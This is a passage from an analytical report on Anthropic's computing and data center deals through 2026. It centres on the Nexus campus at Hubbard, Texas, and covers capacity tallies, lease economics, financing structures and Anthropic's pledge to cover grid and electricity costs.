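Google's stake in the landlord adds little pressure for a higher rent, because Google also owns part of Anthropic. If Anthropic paid an extra $100 million a year and all of it reached the project's owners, Google would receive about $20 million through its stake in the campus and bear about $14 million of the cost through its shares in Anthropic. The higher rent would also increase what Google might have to pay under its guarantee.

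## The campus among Anthropic's other computing deals

Anthropic signed agreements for about 14.8 GW of computing, worth $517 billion, in the eleven months to September 2026. The Information compiled those figures, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report, summarizes them. Hubbard's 500 MW equals about 3% of the 14.8 GW, but it makes up about a quarter of the capacity that outside developers are building for Anthropic with construction loans in place.

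### The deals as of December 2026

The table gives the date of each deal's first announcement or press report. Anthropic rents the building and chips together in a cloud rental, and only the building in a direct lease. Fluidstack's custom-built sites fall between the two, because Fluidstack rents the buildings from their developers and runs them for Anthropic.

| Date | Partner and place | Capacity | Type | Chips | Status |
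|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | About 1 GW | Cloud rental and chip supply | TPUs | Due in 2026 |
| November 2025 | Fluidstack, five sites including Texas, New York and Louisiana | 1,428 MW | Custom-built sites | TPUs | Funded |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to 1 GW | Cloud rental | Nvidia | Contracted in part |
| March 2026 | Nexus, Hubbard, Texas | 500 MW as first reported | Direct lease | TPUs, reportedly | Funded, under construction |
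| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | Chip supply | TPUs | From 2027 |
| April 2026 | CoreWeave | Not known | Cloud rental | Nvidia | Contracted |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Cloud rental | Trainium | Contracted, partly running |
| May 2026 | SpaceX, Memphis area | Two clusters | Cloud rental | Nvidia | Running, since enlarged |
| June 2026 | More than a dozen US sites | Over 1 GW | Preliminary leases | TPUs planned | Not binding |
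| July 2026 | TeraWulf, Kentucky | 401 MW | Direct lease | Not known | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2026 | AMD | Up to 2 GW | Chip supply | AMD | Needs buildings |
| August 2026 | Riot Platforms, United States | 191 MW | Direct lease | Not known | Contracted |
| August 2026 | Macquarie and GIC, United States | Not disclosed | Custom-built sites, leased | Not known | Announced |
| August 2026 | Nscale, West Virginia | 460 MW | Cloud rental | Nvidia | Due in late 2027 |
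| September 2026 | Stream Data Centers | Up to 1 GW | Direct lease | Not known | Early talks |

Amazon's agreement is the largest. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes it as covering up to 5 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3, Amazon's own AI chips. In a smaller deal with Microsoft in November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of cloud computing and to contract for up to 1 GW of capacity, using Nvidia chips.

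The neoclouds and SpaceX supply Nvidia chips too. SpaceX's first contract was worth up to $45 billion, and Forlini reports that further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October. Cape Fear Advisors puts CoreWeave's multi-year contract at a reported $6.8 billion. Kobie (2026), in *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*, writes that Anthropic will pay $45 billion to rent 460 MW for six years at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* also lists a $10 billion contract with Volta in Norway.

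The bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Riot both signed 20-year agreements with Anthropic. Mullick (2026), in *Anthropic signs $19 billion AI data center lease with TeraWulf*, reports that TeraWulf's is worth $19 billion. Riot's is worth $9.1 billion. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* described early talks with a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, names the developer as Stream Data Centers and adds that IREN, another bitcoin miner, has an unannounced deal.

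Anthropic's newest purchase supplies power but no computing. In November it took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio company, for $3.4 billion, according to an FT report cited by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls it the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company. The capacity is close to the 1.6 GW planned at Hubbard, but the generators are probably for other sites. Nexus's permit and pending application cover other manufacturers' machines, so it would need further permission to install Caterpillar's.

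### Where the same megawatts appear twice

The capacity column adds up to well over the true total because it counts some capacity twice, once as chips and once as the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI treats Anthropic's lease of more than 1 GW of TPUs and its five Fluidstack sites as two halves of one project. The 2 GW from AMD, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported in July, will also need data center space. Hubbard's TPUs could easily be part of the 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom.

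The preliminary leases from June probably overlap with other deals too. 董's *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, describes them as letters of intent that gave Anthropic time to examine the developers and their sites, and says Anthropic could still drop any of them. Anthropic signed with TeraWulf in July and Riot in August, so the June leases may have included one or both. They may also have included Hubbard, if some of its four leases were still unsigned in June. The Macquarie and GIC partnership could also take over some of these sites.

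The Information's tally of 14.8 GW seems to leave out Hubbard. Google and Amazon account for 11 GW of it. Microsoft, Fluidstack, Nscale, TeraWulf and Riot would bring the total to almost 14.5 GW, leaving about 300 MW for SpaceX, CoreWeave and everyone else. Hubbard's 500 MW would not fit unless The Information counted its chips under Google. ServerNews also does not name Nexus among the suppliers.

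### Hubbard's share

Hubbard's share depends heavily on how firm a deal must be to count. The table assumes that the 14.8 GW does not already include Hubbard. The 1 GW column shows Hubbard's share if Nexus completes the whole 1.6 GW power plant.

| Measure | Total, with Hubbard at 500 MW | Hubbard's share at 500 MW | Hubbard's share at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15.3 GW | 3% | 6% |
| Contracted, at identified sites of known size | 2.98 GW | 17% | 29% |
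| Funded with construction loans | 1.93 GW | 26% | 41% |
| Running at the end of 2026 | Up to about 5 GW | 0% | 0% |

Announced capacity includes amounts Anthropic may never take, such as the upper part of Amazon's "up to 5 GW". Hubbard's share at 500 MW is about 3% even if the tally already counts its chips under Google.

The measure of contracted capacity covers Hubbard, the Fluidstack sites, Nscale, TeraWulf and Riot. It excludes the big cloud providers because their contracts commit Anthropic to spend money but don't set a firm number of megawatts. Leaving them out makes Hubbard look more important to Anthropic's computing supply than it is.

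Counting contracts in dollars corrects for this. TeraWulf's and Riot's agreements both come to about $2.4 million a year per megawatt, a third more than the Cipher rent at Barber Lake. At $2.4 million per megawatt, 500 MW at Hubbard would cost $1.2 billion a year, or $24 billion over 20 years. That is just under 3% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Adding $17 billion to $20 billion for one set of chips would raise the share to about 5%.

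The measure of funded capacity is the narrowest, because it covers only Hubbard and the Fluidstack sites. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for data centers from their own cash, so their capacity may be funded even without a project loan. In November, TeraWulf was still planning its bond sale for the Kentucky site, and adding that site's 401 MW would cut Hubbard's share from 26% to 21%.

The estimate of running capacity comes from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. Parekh reports that the newsletter projects Anthropic's capacity will grow from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. For comparison, Microsoft's whole Azure cloud ran on about 5 GW at the end of 2023.

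Anthropic's spending suggests that it had less than 5 GW of computing capacity in the autumn. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $3.3 billion a month. That would rent about 2.4 GW at Nscale's price, or about 4 GW at the cheaper long-term cloud rates Parekh cites. Anthropic would therefore need to add a large amount of capacity in the last few months of the year to reach 5 GW by the end of it.

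Hubbard's share of running capacity will stay small for some time. If its first building opens in late 2027 with 125 to 250 MW, it will supply 1% to 3% of the 9.5 GW projected for that year. In 2028 the first phase could supply 3% to 7% of the total if Nexus gets its turbine permit in time.

Only the long-run plan would make Hubbard one of Anthropic's main sources of computing. With the same allowances for reserves and cooling, 7.7 GW of generators could run about 4.8 GW of computers. That would be about a quarter of all the capacity announced so far, though other sites would grow in the meantime. Nobody has financed the expansion.

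### From renting computing to leasing sites

Anthropic began by renting cloud capacity and moved in steps toward leasing data centers directly. The Fluidstack program of November 2025 gave it custom-built sites, but with Fluidstack as the intermediary between it and the landlords. At Hubbard, Anthropic is itself the tenant. It then formed a leasing team under Tim Hughes, previously chief development officer at Stack Infrastructure, a large data center developer. The team reportedly includes two former Google executives. It aims to secure at least 10 GW over the next several years. Hubbard would provide 5% of 10 GW if it supplies 500 MW, and 10% if it supplies 1 GW.

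Anthropic still rents computing capacity from cloud providers alongside these leases. TeraWulf's and Riot's agreements total $28 billion over 20 years, while SpaceX's contracts alone could cost Anthropic more than four times as much by 2029. 董 expects that, for the foreseeable future, Anthropic will lease much less capacity directly than it rents from cloud providers.

A company that leases a building usually also buys and runs the servers in it. Leasing therefore gives Anthropic more control over the price and supply of chips, and later over server racks and network equipment. Anthropic also relies less on cloud providers that compete with it, although Google's role at Hubbard limits that benefit there.

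In its S-1, Anthropic says it expects "long-term economic advantages" from leasing directly. Roughly estimated, leasing directly could cost $11 million a year per megawatt, a third less than the $16.3 million that Nscale will charge. That total includes about $8.1 million to repay the $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs over five years at 5.75%, $2.4 million for rent at TeraWulf's rate, and about $0.5 million for electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour.

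But Nscale's price is for Nvidia's next-generation chips, which may do more work per megawatt, and it includes running the machines. The saving could disappear against a cheaper cloud provider. The long-term cloud rates in Parekh's newsletter work out to about $9.8 million a year per megawatt, which is less than the direct route costs. Direct leasing may save money mainly in the longer term, when Anthropic can put a second and third set of chips into a building whose rent it has already fixed.

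Leasing from many developers helps Anthropic add computing capacity faster because it can build in several places at once, and the bitcoin miners among those developers already have grid connections. Opening early is very valuable if demand holds up. Vaughan writes in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that every server Anthropic plugs in sooner "could be wildly profitable".

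Parekh's estimates are for River Bend, a Fluidstack site in Louisiana with 245 MW of usable computing. Opening it a month early could bring in $1.3 billion or more, while renting the same computing from a cloud provider would cost about $200 million. If HB1, the first Hubbard building, has 250 MW, a month's delay there would cost Anthropic a similar amount in revenue. These estimates assume that every computer serves paying customers, but Anthropic uses most of its computing to develop new models, so the immediate loss would probably be much smaller.

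### What Anthropic takes on

Leasing gives Anthropic more control but commits it for much longer. Anthropic could leave its original $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, after paying about $3.75 billion. A 20-year building lease normally offers no such exit. Global Data Center Hub, citing the S-1, reports that Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to more than six times that by June 2026. Kahn's worry about customers who can leave at short notice therefore applies more strongly to the leases than to a contract like SpaceX's.

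Anthropic also becomes more exposed to construction problems. If Amazon finishes a building late, it can often serve the customer from another. Nexus has no other campus, so a delay at Hubbard would leave Anthropic without the computing, possibly after it had ordered the chips. Anthropic usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months in advance, so it would have little time to find a substitute.

Anthropic now sometimes takes on part of the developer's job. Examples include the $3.4 billion of generators and its guarantee of up to $500 million for the power contract of a US company that rents out data center space.

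### Three ways to own and pay for a site

At Hubbard, at the Fluidstack sites and in the partnership with Macquarie and GIC, other companies pay for buildings dedicated to Anthropic. The deals differ in who owns the buildings and who guarantees the rent. The table uses Lake Mariner, in New York State, as the Fluidstack example because Epoch AI describes its contracts in the most detail.

| | Hubbard | Lake Mariner | Macquarie and GIC |
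|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | Nexus and its investors, reportedly including Google | TeraWulf's project companies | Theseus Infrastructure |
| Who borrows | Nexus's companies | TeraWulf's project companies | Not disclosed |
| Who rents it | Anthropic | Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who guarantees the rent | Google | Google | No guarantor announced |
| Who supplies power | Nexus, from its own gas plant | The public grid | Not disclosed |

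TeraWulf has to finish the buildings at Lake Mariner. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it receives it, and Google's guarantee begins at the same time. The initial lease runs for ten years, half as long as Anthropic's initial commitment in Kentucky. Fluidstack can then leave or use the first of two five-year extension options.

Lake Mariner's lenders depend on rent from Fluidstack, an intermediary that could fail even if Anthropic keeps paying its bills. This is one reason they wanted Google's support. At Hubbard, Anthropic pays rent directly to Nexus, and the lenders instead bear the risk that Nexus finishes its power station late.

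The amount borrowed for Hubbard also suggests that its first phase has grown to about 1 GW of computers. The five Fluidstack sites have $15.2 billion of debt for 1,428 MW, an average of $10.6 million per megawatt, with individual sites ranging from about $8 million to $13 million. Hubbard's debt would be $32 million per megawatt if it paid for only 500 MW. If it paid for 1 GW, the debt would be $12 million to $13 million per megawatt after subtracting the $3 billion to $4 billion for the gas plant, which is within the range of the other sites.

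Theseus, the Macquarie and GIC venture, puts more of its owners' own money at risk. Macquarie Asset Management is part of an Australian financial group, and GIC is a Singaporean state investment fund. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus jointly with GIC and supply most of the equity for each project. Theseus will develop and run the sites and lease them to Anthropic under long contracts. The partners gave no sites, capacities, budget or dates.

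With more equity, Theseus may need less outside support than Nexus, which appears to have relied almost entirely on debt. It might still want a guarantee from Google, since its lenders would also depend on Anthropic's rent for many years. Its advantage over Hubbard for Anthropic is that its two wealthy owners could pay for many sites, whereas Nexus had to find new investors and lenders at each stage of its first site.

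Nscale's campus is more like Hubbard's in its power supply, because it will have its own power plant. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* puts the cost of the complete site at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March 2026 but withdrew that summer, and Anthropic took its place. The episode shows that a preliminary agreement guarantees little, but that a developer with a power supply can quickly find another tenant while demand is strong.

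### The promise on electricity costs

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. Connecting one to the grid may require new transmission lines or substations, and utilities often spread that cost over all their customers. A large new buyer also pushes up the market price of electricity until someone builds more generation. Anthropic has promised to cover both costs.

Anthropic will pay higher monthly charges to cover 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including any share that consumers would otherwise pay. It will also work to bring new power generation online to match its needs. Where that generation isn't ready, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices, and cover the increase. The S-1 also mentions the commitment, so investors know that it could cost them money.

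The promise should cost Anthropic very little at Hubbard. The campus almost certainly has no grid connection, so it requires no grid upgrades and doesn't compete with households for electricity. Its gas plant would also meet the aim of adding new generation. The promise would help consumers far more at a site such as Lake Mariner, which draws power from the grid.

Hubbard could still affect electricity bills indirectly, through its demand for gas. At full output, a 1.6 GW plant would burn about 1% of the gas that Texas produces. Gas-fired power stations often set the state's electricity price, so extra demand for gas can raise household bills. The effect of one campus would probably be too small to measure, but the 24 GW of similar plants that Texas has already permitted for data centers could have a noticeable effect. Anthropic's promise concerns electricity demand and the grid, and may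 not cover higher gas prices.

Because the Hubbard campus will stay off the grid, it avoids imposing costs on Texas ratepayers, but it also will not help pay for the grid. Analysts cited by Parekh argue that a large customer that agrees to switch off for a few peak hours a year can lower everyone else's share of a utility's fixed costs by spreading them over more sales. The pledge does not cover the noise, air pollution and water use that Hill County residents complained about.

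If Nexus later connected the campus to the grid, for example because the turbine permit did not arrive, Anthropic would then have to pay for all the necessary upgrades and for any rise in local electricity prices that its demand caused.
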